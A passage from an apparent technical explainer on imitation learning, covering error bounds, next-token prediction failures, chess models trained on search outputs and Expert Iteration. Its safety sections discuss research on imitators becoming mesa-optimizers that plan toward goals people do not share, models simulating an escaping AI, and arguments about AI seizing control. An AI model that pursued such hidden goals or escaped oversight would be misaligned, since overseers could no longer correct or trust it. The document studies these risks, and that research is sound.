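The squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and student's trajectory distributions is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. If the expert always produces the same trajectory and the student reproduces it with probability q, the distance is 2 − 2√q. This is 0.01 when q is 0.99, and 0.79 for the student that completes 100 steps in 37% of its attempts.

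Suppose training selects the policy with the lowest summed log loss on n recorded trajectories, from a finite set Π that contains the expert's policy. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The number of steps does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2 × 16.8 / 1,000, or about 0.034, whether the trajectories have 10 steps or 10,000.

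Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert is deterministic, the student's return falls short of the expert's by at most 4D² times the largest possible return. In the example this bound is about 13% of the largest possible return, and with 10,000 trajectories it would be 1.3%.

The proof is based on the probability that the student and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. Until the first disagreement they pass through the same states, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. The expert's recordings therefore also provide information about the student's episodes. After a disagreement, the student can lose at most the whole return.

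The older argument multiplied the average error per step by T, which combines two worst cases that need not occur together. An average error of 1% over 100-step episodes could come from one deviation in every episode, or from one episode in 100 that goes wrong at every step. The first pattern would ruin far more episodes. The second is why the average error per step may not fall as episodes get longer. Counting episodes with any error avoids combining the two cases. The 37% figure is still correct for a student that errs independently on 1% of steps, but the theorem implies that enough recordings will rule out such a student.

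The result depends on several conditions. One is that the total return stays within a fixed range however long the task is. Another is that the same parameters choose the actions at every step, as they do in a language model. If every step had its own separate policy, the logarithm of |Π| would grow with the number of steps. For deterministic experts, the bounds on lost return grow as follows:

| | One set of parameters for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
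|---|---|---|
| Total return of at most 1 | No growth | In proportion to T |
| Return of up to 1 per step | In proportion to T | In proportion to T² |

Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always beat the linear growth in the bottom left cell, even if it can query the expert, as DAgger does. Querying can still help in particular problems. In one of their constructions, the expert's first move is extremely complicated to imitate, but a mistake on it is easy to correct at the second step. A student that can ask the expert about its own mistakes learns the correction instead of the first move, while a plain clone has to learn the first move.

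Experts that act with some randomness, as human demonstrators usually do, are harder to match. The upper bound on the shortfall then generally falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories, so a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, a student may need a number of trajectories proportional to T², even with shared parameters.

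The size of the policy set also limits what the formula can guarantee for modern networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so the bound would be useful only with more than 11 billion trajectories. Foster and colleagues have versions for infinite sets that depend on subtler measures of complexity, but the finite formula is better read as a description of how error depends on length than as a prediction for a large model.

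They tested that account with experts trained by RL on Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player destroys enemies. The clones had the same architecture as the experts but started from fresh random weights, so some setting of their weights would reproduce the expert exactly. The researchers varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's average return constant. As episodes got longer, the gap between the clones' return and the expert's stayed roughly the same in Walker2d and shrank in BeamRider, possibly because longer recordings contain more examples.

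Errors did grow with length in two other tasks. In one, a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. In the other, where errors grew only slightly, a car had to avoid obstacles on the way to a goal. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the experts becoming more complex as the tasks got longer, and the experts' weights, their rough measure of complexity, did grow. Longer plans are often more complicated too, so the bracket task may be a better guide to far-sighted experts than a walking figure that repeats its stride.

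### When the student cannot represent the expert

The bound assumes that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. A small model that copies a large one may have no such setting. No such setting exists when the student lacks information the expert relied on, as with the clone that had no information about what collecting would yield.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that training may not find the best policy available. It compares the trained student's squared Hellinger distance with that of the best policy in the set. An algorithm's approximation factor is the ratio of the first to the second that it can guarantee, given plenty of data. For the log loss, this factor grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

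A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert always performs the same 1,000 steps in a given situation, and there are only two candidate students:

- Student A is perfect except in one rare situation, which comes up in one episode out of 10,000. There it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 1%.
- Student B gives the expert's action a probability of 99.96% at every step of every episode.

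A's average loss per episode is 1,000 × 4.6 / 10,000, or 0.46, because the rare situation adds a large loss at each of its 1,000 steps. B's average loss is 1,000 × 0.0004, or 0.40. Training selects B, even though B completes only 67% of episodes without deviating, compared with 99.99% for A.

If a candidate gives zero probability to something the expert does, a single recording of that action makes the candidate's loss infinite, and the approximation factor can be infinite too. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, when the expert is a model whose probabilities are available, mixing some of them into the loss prevents this. But they also prove that, for any method that minimizes a sum of per-step losses, the approximation factor still grows at least in proportion to the number of steps in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

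That proof uses a special construction. Each step has a separate policy, unlike in a language model, and the best available policy differs from the expert by only 2^−T. At 100 steps, this distance is still tiny after being multiplied by 100. The theorem shows that no choice of per-step loss can remove the growth in general, but it does not show that a language model's long outputs must be bad.

A loss on whole trajectories can avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, which compares two policies by the ratio of the probabilities they give to each complete trajectory and limits how much any one trajectory can count. In the example above, the rare situation would then count once per episode instead of a thousand times, and the method would choose A. It is impractical for large models because it has to search for the best policy and its strongest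 rival at the same time. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can improve greatly on the per-step losses in general. But for sequences made up of two symbols and a simple class of models, an efficient algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of K steps reduces the factor from T to about T/K, for any fixed K.

### When actions are continuous

A student can match a token or a chess move exactly, but not a continuous value such as a steering angle. If a deterministic expert steers at 10 degrees and a deterministic student steers at 10.001, their trajectories never coincide, so the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectory distributions is 2, the maximum. The length-independent bound still holds in principle, but it is useful only when this distance is small, and no amount of data makes it small for such a student.

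Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, in some stable systems, a smooth, deterministic student imitating a smooth, deterministic expert makes an error when acting that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data. Stable here means that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. If errors grew by 10% per step, for example, an error of a tenth of a millimeter would become about 1.4 meters after 100 steps.

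The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The recordings do not contain enough information to tell which system the student is in, and the control that stabilizes one system destabilizes the other. Both systems are stable when left alone, so a student that did nothing would be safe in either, but it would match the expert's recorded actions poorly. Any student that matches them well destabilizes one of the systems, and small errors then compound.

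The theorem also covers inverse reinforcement learning and offline RL, which trains on recordings with rewards, as long as the learner cannot interact further with the environment or the expert. This failure is therefore not specific to the one-step loss. Scoring the learner on the later consequences of its actions would not supply the missing information about how the system responds.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain cloning keeps the errors under control if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around its usual path, provided that the expert is smooth and stabilizes the system. A more complex student can also avoid their worst case. For example, it can use action chunking, committing to several actions before looking at the state again, or a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise and can vary its randomness from state to state.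 If the system is unstable when left alone, however, there are problems that no method can solve from recordings alone.

In a simulation of their hard stable system, the errors of ordinary cloning with squared error loss compounded badly. A diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions helped further. A policy that commits to a chunk reacts less often to its own errors, which in this system fade if nothing reacts to them. Doing nothing or acting at random caused larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy. The Walker2d clones also had continuous actions but did not get worse over longer episodes, so errors in such tasks do not always grow exponentially.

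### Drift and different goals

The Hellinger bound also limits how often a student can do things that the expert never does. In the formula for D², a trajectory with zero probability under the expert contributes exactly its probability under the student, so all such trajectories together have a probability of at most D². In the example with 1,000 recordings, the student would do something the expert never does in at most 3.4% of episodes, whether that was getting stuck behind an obstacle or carrying out an elaborate plan of its own.

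Near-perfect imitation is therefore a strong condition. In the environment where the recordings were made, a student that meets it performs about as well as the expert over the long term. It could carry out a different long plan there only in the small share of episodes in which it departs from the expert. As with perfect imitation, this guarantee does not extend to new environments, and it does not establish which goal produces the matching behavior.

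The failures in these studies look like drift. Mario pushes against an obstacle because the recordings never covered that position, and the unstable controller overreacts to its own small errors. Neither failure requires the student to have a goal that the expert lacked. Particular remedies also reduce drift. For example, the kart stopped falling once the human had labeled the states around its mistakes. The mathematics does not rule out a student that pursues some other goal after leaving the expert's path, because the loss never scored it there, but the loss also gave it no training in how to pursue one.

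## Learning from human demonstrations and text

People who plan leave behind records in which early steps depend on later ones. Euclid's proof that no finite list contains every prime number begins by multiplying the listed primes and adding 1. The reason for adding 1 becomes clear only a few lines later, when dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. The writer added the 1 because they already knew they would need that remainder.

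A model that predicts this proof one token at a time gets a lower loss if it gives the 1 a higher probability. It may have memorized such a famous proof, but with an unfamiliar one it would help to work out where the argument is heading. Looking ahead also lowers the loss on the record of a chess game in which a player gives up her queen to force checkmate three moves later, even though the loss only scores the next move. A model that goes by what moves usually look like might give the sacrifice a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.61, while one that finds the checkmate might give it 90%, for a loss of 0.11.

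These records leave out most of the planning. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and a game record omits the moves that the player considered and rejected. The model trains on the results of the planning and has to reconstruct how to get them.

### Kinds of myopia in language models

**Cognitive myopia** means that a model does not consider the future at all. Next-token training does not encourage this, because thinking ahead often helps predict the next token, as in the chess game.

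**Value myopia** means that a model's only goal is to predict the next token accurately. The next-token loss seems to encourage this, but in a transformer, the network design behind most language models, it can also train computation at one position to help with later predictions. A transformer computes intermediate results at each position in the text, and later positions can read them. When training adjusts the network to predict the twentieth token better, it also adjusts the earlier computations that the twentieth position used. For example, the next word after "The Eiffel Tower" is probably "is", but interpretability researchers have found that models already retrieve facts about a subject, such as its location, when they reach its name. A model with limited capacity may even predict an easy token less accurately in order to predict a later, harder one better.

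Designers can block this by preventing the loss at later positions from adjusting earlier computations. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, informally compared four transformers modified in this way with four ordinary ones. The modification reduced performance only slightly at 117 million parameters, but the reduction grew with model size, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers published no figures and warned against treating the experiments as strong evidence.

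**Consequence-blindness** means that a model chooses its outputs without regard to their effects on the future. Training on fixed text encourages this. Suppose 90% of stories continue from a certain point with a twist that makes the rest hard to predict, and 10% with a cliché that makes it easy. The model gets its lowest average loss at that point, about 0.33, by giving the two continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%. Giving each 50% would raise the loss to 0.69 without making the rest of the story easier to predict, because the next input comes from the recorded story whatever the model predicted. Training therefore never rewards a model for steering the text toward something predictable. This reasoning depends on fixed targets, and it becomes less reliable when the training text includes the model's own earlier output.

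A consequence-blind model has no reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown for the sake of its later predictions. But it can still predict people who do such things, which is another route to far-sighted behavior. If a user asks a capable model how a particular entrepreneur would run a business, and the model can keep up the simulation indefinitely, its outputs will serve the entrepreneur's long-term goals. A model fine-tuned on a short-sighted task might also lapse into simulating a far-sighted character, such as a fictional AI that wants to escape. Users can already get models to abandon their fine-tuned behavior and play a character, but it is speculative that a model would adopt a character's goals for long.

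### A task where next-token training fails

The loss rewards foresight, but training does not always find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a simple path-finding task. In their graphs, several separate paths lead outward from a central start node, and the goal is the last node of one of them. For example, two paths might run

- 7 → 12 → 31 → 4 → 88
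- 7 → 55 → 20 → 63 → 9

The model receives the connections in random order, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 9. It has to write 7, 55, 20, 63, 9. The difficult choice is the first step after 7, where it must pick 55 over 12. It could follow both paths to see which reaches 9. More simply, it could work backward from 9, since only one connection leads into each node.

During training, however, the model always sees the correct earlier nodes. To predict 20, it only has to find the connection that starts at 55 and copy the other end. It can predict 63 and 9 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

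The shortcut removes about 96% of the loss, even though the model learns nothing about how to reach the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan drew node labels from 100 possible values, so a model that guesses at random has a loss of 4.61 per node, or 18.4 for the four nodes after the start. With the shortcut, three of those losses fall to nearly zero. The remaining node must be 12 or 55, and guessing between them gives a loss of 0.69.

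The loss on that remaining node still rewards planning, but it provides little guidance. Working backward takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup usually makes the answer wrong. The model could have learned each lookup separately from the later nodes, but it already predicts them with the shortcut. A learner with ten candidate operations for each of five steps would have to search 100,000 combinations with no sign that it was getting closer. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that this search takes exponential time under certain assumptions. Those assumptions can fail if, for example, the model has already learned path-finding from step-by-step examples.

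They trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On most kinds of graph, the models learned the training examples perfectly but did no better on new graphs of the same shape than picking a path at random. To test for the shortcut, they gave the models a randomly chosen first node. The models nearly always followed the path from that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

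These are GPT-2 Large's success rates on new graphs under ordinary training and two alternatives:

| Number of paths | Nodes per path, with start | Ordinary training | Earlier nodes hidden | Path written in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

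Replacing the earlier nodes with a meaningless token makes the model predict the whole path from the graph alone. This removes the shortcut but makes training harder, and the models without pretraining failed on all but the simplest graphs. When the path is written in reverse, the model can find each node from the previous one with a single lookup.

The reversed results show that a one-step loss can teach this task if the targets are in a helpful order. The failure also differs from the compounding errors of the previous section, because the small transformer accurately completed even paths of length 40 when given the correct first node. It does not contradict the length-independent bound on imitation error, because 200,000 examples are far too few for that bound to be useful with networks of this size.

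Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have the same problem. A model trained on novels might learn to explain a friend's betrayal using the backstory already in the text, without learning to plan that backstory before writing the betrayal. They did not test this or very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

### Ways around the shortcut

Later work has mostly confirmed the failure and clarified its cause. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that a transformer can represent the solution, but this leaves open whether ordinary training can find it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) blames optimization under the next-token objective and calls the task a "minimal textbook adversarial example" to next-token learning. The task is therefore deliberately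 hard, and results on it do not show how often ordinary text has this structure.

Many of the proposed fixes make the model predict more than the next token. After reading 7, for example, it might have to predict 55, 20 and 63 together, so it cannot use 55 to look up 20. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), this kind of training consistently outperformed next-token training on these graphs, number puzzles and logic problems. The paper also introduces a task based on binary trees in which the previous node does not reveal the next one, so the shortcut fails even with next-token training.

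Training a model to predict a few tokens ahead is not always enough to solve graph problems. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares several objectives on graphs with five paths of length five. Models that predicted four tokens at once failed, while a model that learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved every test graph. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead trains a model to predict its next internal state. This worked on every graph shape tested, while three methods based on predicting additional tokens did not.

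Diffusion language models start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, so they can begin near the goal. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), these models reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five paths, where an ordinary model stayed at the chance rate of one in five. Some training runs still stagnated, apparently because the models did not learn to solve the task by working backward.

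Another approach keeps the ordinary loss and changes the text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a future subgoal into the training data, so the model writes the subgoal before the steps that lead to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan likewise suggest training on written-out reasoning, though they doubt this would be easy for stories. If the backward search from 9 appeared in the text before the answer, each of its steps would be a single lookup. A model trained with a per-step loss learns to plan ahead more easily when the text records people's planning as well as its results.

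### Outplaying the players in the data

Human records also contain mistakes, but a model that imitates them can still outperform the people who made them. In the second section's spend-or-save example, a clone that always took the most common action beat an expert that saved in only 80% of games. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in chess.

Transformers with 50 million parameters learned to predict chess games from Lichess one character at a time. Each model trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and never saw a board or a statement of the rules. The models then played at different sampling temperatures, which control how strongly a model favors its most probable outputs. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its top choice, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played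 at a level of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players in its data.

The explanation begins with what the cross-entropy loss learns from a mixture of people. If k players are equally likely to have supplied the move in any position x, the best-fitting model gives each move y the average of their probabilities:

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

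Sampling from this average amounts to picking a player at random for every move. Zhang and colleagues prove that this strategy cannot earn a higher expected reward than the best player. But at a low temperature, the model plays the move with the highest probability in the average, which works like a majority vote.

Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings but picks randomly among four moves in endgames, while another does the reverse. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player is right 62.5% of the time. In either phase, averaging the two players' move probabilities gives the best move 62.5% and each of the other three 12.5%. A model that samples from this average does no better than the players, but one that always picks the most probable move is right every time.

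The vote helps only if players make different mistakes. If most players make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model repeat it more reliably. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the third model's failure. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player may not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Moves were less varied in the data with the higher rating limits, which fits this explanation, although the researchers could only measure this in positions that occurred more than 100 times.

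The improvement was concentrated in certain positions, which matters because avoiding a blunder at a critical moment can decide a game. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions.

The model's strategic foresight still comes from the players. It can carry out a plan that many of them see but make mistakes in executing. However, voting will not produce a combination that nearly all of them miss. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results show that the model removes errors, and provide no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

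### Whether imitating humans is safe

In a 2019 forum post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, machine learning researcher David Krueger raised the concern that training a model to imitate people could produce a dangerous planner. He argued that a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn to imitate human decisions by approximating the process behind them, which includes planning. The model probably won't learn that process exactly, so it might plan toward goals that people don't share.

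In Krueger's example, a human plans a limited number of steps ahead, and the AI infers a planner without that limit. The loss may not correct this, because if the benefits of every recorded decision arrive within two steps, a planner that looks two steps ahead and one that looks a thousand steps ahead can make the same choices and receive the same loss.

Krueger later described his argument as a claim that imitating a planner is especially likely to produce mesa-optimization. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined this term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Krueger was quite uncertain how much the problem mattered, because a rough copy of the planner might be good enough and designers could choose models that are unlikely to plan.

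The path-finding experiments show that imitating the results of planning does not always teach a model to plan. But those models imitated poorly on new graphs, and Krueger was worried about models that imitate well.

In the comments under *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, one reader asked which proposals the argument threatened. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had by then proposed imitating only a small part of human behavior, in the hope that a model could learn it exactly. He planned to break hard questions into simpler ones until a person could answer the simplest with little planning, then build capable systems from many such answers. The reader acknowledged that Krueger's problem could return when a new model is trained to imitate the combined system. The proposed safeguard was an overseer who would look inside that model during training and steer it away from harmful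 behavior. Krueger replied that his point was not specific to humans. He thought the intuition that supervised learning is safe had some validity but could create false confidence.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the argument more directly. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be imitating humans very badly. They interpret Krueger as claiming that "do X optimally" is often simpler than "do X as a human would", so a model biased toward simple explanations will learn the former. They answer that even very careful human work looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to ensure success, so a model that has to explain all of its training data would learn the difference. They also argue that a planning routine inside an imitator would not act on its own plans. For example,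 it could work out which emails a person would send to get a computer built, but this would have no effect unless somebody sent them.

Krueger called a similar objection from an earlier discussion "very good" but was not sure how decisive it was. He pictured a neural network learning through a series of sudden insights. It might discover planning in general before it learned the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and it could be dangerous in between. This danger would pass if training continued long enough on data that revealed those limits. Cohen and Hutter's argument is therefore most persuasive for highly accurate imitators and weaker for partly trained ones, or for situations unlike any in the data.

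*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* proposes an imitator that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The learner keeps several plausible models of the person it imitates, and asks when they predict different actions. In Krueger's example, the two-step and thousand-step planners would act differently the first time a choice had important consequences more than two steps away, so the learner would ask before acting. The paper gives a mathematical bound on what a mesa-optimizer could achieve under this method, but does not claim that eliminating mesa-optimizers would be easy in practice.

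These defenses apply only to systems that just imitate. Suppose an AI learns to play Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, and its designers then train it with RL to maximize its score. It would probably stop being kind fairly soon, however well it had imitated the people at first.

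## Learning from the outputs of search

Records of human play cover only the positions that came up, but researchers can run a search program on any position and record its output. A network trained on enough of these outputs can respond to new positions in a single pass, without simulating future moves. Researchers call this **amortized search**, because the computation spent on search during training is reused for every later move.

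### How search improves a move

Many of these programs use **Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS), which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe as a series of quick simulated games from the current position. While a simulated game passes through positions the program already knows, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

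$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

where n(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the move in position s, n(s) is the number of visits to the position, and r(s, a) is the total reward from those tries. The first term is the move's average result so far, and the second is a bonus for moves with few tries. When the game reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree, plays random moves to the end, and updates the counts and rewards along the path.

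Suppose the program has tried one move 80 times with an average result of 0.50 and another 20 times with an average of 0.45. With c = 0.5, the first scores 0.62 and the second 0.69, so the next simulation tries the second. The program picks the opponent's replies by the same rule from the opponent's side, so the average for a move that only works against weak replies gradually falls. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

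If a search looks only a few moves ahead, a queen sacrifice just looks like a lost queen. With enough simulations, most of them follow the strongest replies, so the move's average value reflects the checkmate at the end. The label "sacrifice the queen" is therefore based on the results of all those simulations.

### A fixed search program as teacher

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search program's skill a network can learn this way. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish, which uses a different search algorithm from MCTS, spent 50 milliseconds on each move. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion action values.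 A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to compute those values.

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of target, all with variants of the cross-entropy loss:

- **Action values.** The network sees a position and a move, and predicts which of 128 ranges Stockfish's win percentage falls in. To play, it scores every legal move and takes the best.
- **State values.** The network predicts the win percentage of a position. To play, it scores every position one move away and picks the worst one for the opponent.
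- **Behavior cloning.** The network predicts Stockfish's best move directly.

Small models trained on these targets scored 83.3%, 77.5% and 65.7% on puzzles. Action values seem to have an advantage mostly because each position supplies about 29 of them but only one best move. The gap shrank considerably when all three models trained on the same number of examples.

The largest model had 270 million parameters and trained on action values. The Elo ratings in the table below come from a tournament among the programs. On this scale, a player rated 400 higher than an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent.

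| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

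Memorization can't explain the transformer's result, because almost every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

On Lichess, the transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against bots. Its teacher was rated 2713 against bots, so the transformer's higher rating against humans does not show that it outplayed its teacher. To explain the gap between the transformer's two ratings, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost positions that bots play on, that ratings in the two pools of players may be poorly matched, and that bots may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

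### What the student misses

With a gap of 412 points, the student would score about 8.5% against its teacher. The student also fails 23 times as many puzzles as the teacher. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether larger models would close the gap or whether a different kind of network would be needed.

The targets caused part of the problem. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a percentage. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same target. In one game, a smaller model passed over the quicker mate, and it could have kept switching between winning plans without completing any. A discount factor of 0.99 per move would have broken the tie by scoring the two mates at 0.970 and 0.951. Instead, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored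 above 99%, so the student got some help from search in positions it had nearly won.

The student's input also omitted earlier moves, so it could not detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which ends the game in a draw. Imitating the same labels more accurately would not have fixed either problem.

Other failures occur in positions that require looking further ahead. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested a network that imitates Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses MCTS. Without search, the network solved 99.9% of mate-in-one puzzles, 92.6% of mate-in-three puzzles and 58.0% of mate-in-five puzzles. A search program can spend longer on a deep position, but this network does the same amount of computation on every move.

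Miłosz and colleagues also point out that the best move for a player that searches may not be best for one that cannot. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if the player finds five exact moves afterwards. A search program finds all five, so it sacrifices. A student that finds each one 80% of the time would win only 33% of those games, and should prefer a quiet move that wins 55% of the time. The student also reaches positions that its teacher would have avoided, the problem DAgger addresses.

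To see how much these mismatches hurt the network's play, they trained it further with RL on games it played against itself without search. About 2,000 training steps raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% but added at most about 17 ± 8 Elo points. Imitation had apparently left little that a short run of RL could recover. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice.

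A copy trained on puzzles alone solved 96.8% of them but lost about 260 Elo points, so a high puzzle score is weak evidence of good play over a whole game.

### Stronger students without search

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe the network that Miłosz and colleagues started from. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adapts its attention to the ways pieces move. They trained it on a fixed set of games that Leela had played against itself with 600 search steps per move. With 191 million parameters, it was rated 2374 when it played its top move directly. The ChessBench model was rated 2299 and needed about 56 times as much computation per move. When the network instead scored every position one move away, its rating was 2466.

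Networks trained on self-play games from different underlying models reached almost the same strength. Monroe and colleagues conclude that the teacher's strength with search matters far more than the kind of network it uses.

These ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the three ChessBench models against Stockfish and got 2403, 2584 and 2505 for the models with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. The smallest had been rated 2025 in the original tournament, and the middle one now ranked above the largest. This makes it hard to say exactly how far the best students are from their teachers. Miłosz and colleagues also avoid calling the students grandmasters, because the evidence from games against humans comes mostly from online blitz, and nobody has tested the students at classical time controls.

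Changing the starting position reduces performance more. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the 270M ChessBench model drops toward amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. The rules for moving pieces stay almost the same, so a search program can still work out the consequences of each move. A student that stores the results of earlier searches depends on those results carrying over to the new positions.

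Some evidence suggests that these students do more than store results. Miłosz and colleagues cite interpretability studies of Leela's networks. One found signs that a network represents good future moves while selecting the current one. Another found that the middle layers of a smaller network often identified the winning move, but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. Training on one move at a time may therefore produce some internal lookahead, although these findings do not show that the network runs a search like its teacher's.

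### Putting the student inside the search

All these students learned from fixed targets. If the search program uses the student's own judgment, each improvement in the student also improves the next set of targets. Anthony and colleagues call this **Expert Iteration**, and it works as follows:

1. The current network plays against itself, and the researchers collect positions from its games.
2. A tree search, guided by the network, analyzes each position.
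3. A new network learns to imitate the results of the search.
4. The new network replaces the old one in the search, and the process starts again.

They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. The network could learn only the move that the search chose, or it could learn how the search divided its simulations among all the moves. The second option has the loss

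$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss with the search's visit shares in place of a single correct answer. It penalizes a network only slightly for misranking moves with similar visit shares. If two moves receive 52% and 48% of the visits, a network that swaps these probabilities has a loss only 0.003 above the minimum. A network trained on visit shares predicted the search's move about as well as one trained on single answers, but it was 50 Elo points stronger.

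After training on 100,000 positions and another 300,000 collected with DAgger, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, so one pass through the network played about as well as a search with 10,000 simulations.

Anthony and colleagues then added the network to the search by giving a bonus to moves the network favored. The combination won 97% of its games against the original search, while the original search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The network could then improve by training on the output of this stronger search. As the loop continued, later networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier combinations of network and search. The final program, playing with search, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 iterations per move.

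Without step 4, the version of this method that keeps all its earlier data would be DAgger, whose expert never improves.

AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applies the same loop on a larger scale. Its network outputs move probabilities p and a prediction v of the game's result. If the search returns probabilities π and the game ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), the loss for a position is

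$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term has a target, z, that depends on the game's outcome and is known only after the game. The middle term trains the policy to imitate the search one move at a time. The last term penalizes large network weights θ. The search uses v to judge positions instead of playing random moves to the end, so information about distant results reaches the policy through the search.

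AlphaZero started from random play, and in chess it passed Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialized processors. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero used search in that match. As the table above shows, a version of its policy network is much weaker when it plays without search.

### Why a supervised loop optimizes return

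Each update in this loop is ordinary supervised learning, and no gradient passes through the search. The loop still improves long-run results because it approximates **policy iteration**. This classic RL method alternates between estimating the action values of the current policy π and creating a new policy π′ that takes the highest-value action in every state.

The new policy π′ is at least as good as the old policy π. In any state, taking the action with the highest value under π once and then following π is at least as good as following π from the start. The same is true in each later state, so π can be replaced with π′ everywhere without making the result worse. If no action improves on π in any state, π is optimal. With a finite number of states and actions, exact policy iteration finds an optimal policy after a finite number of rounds.

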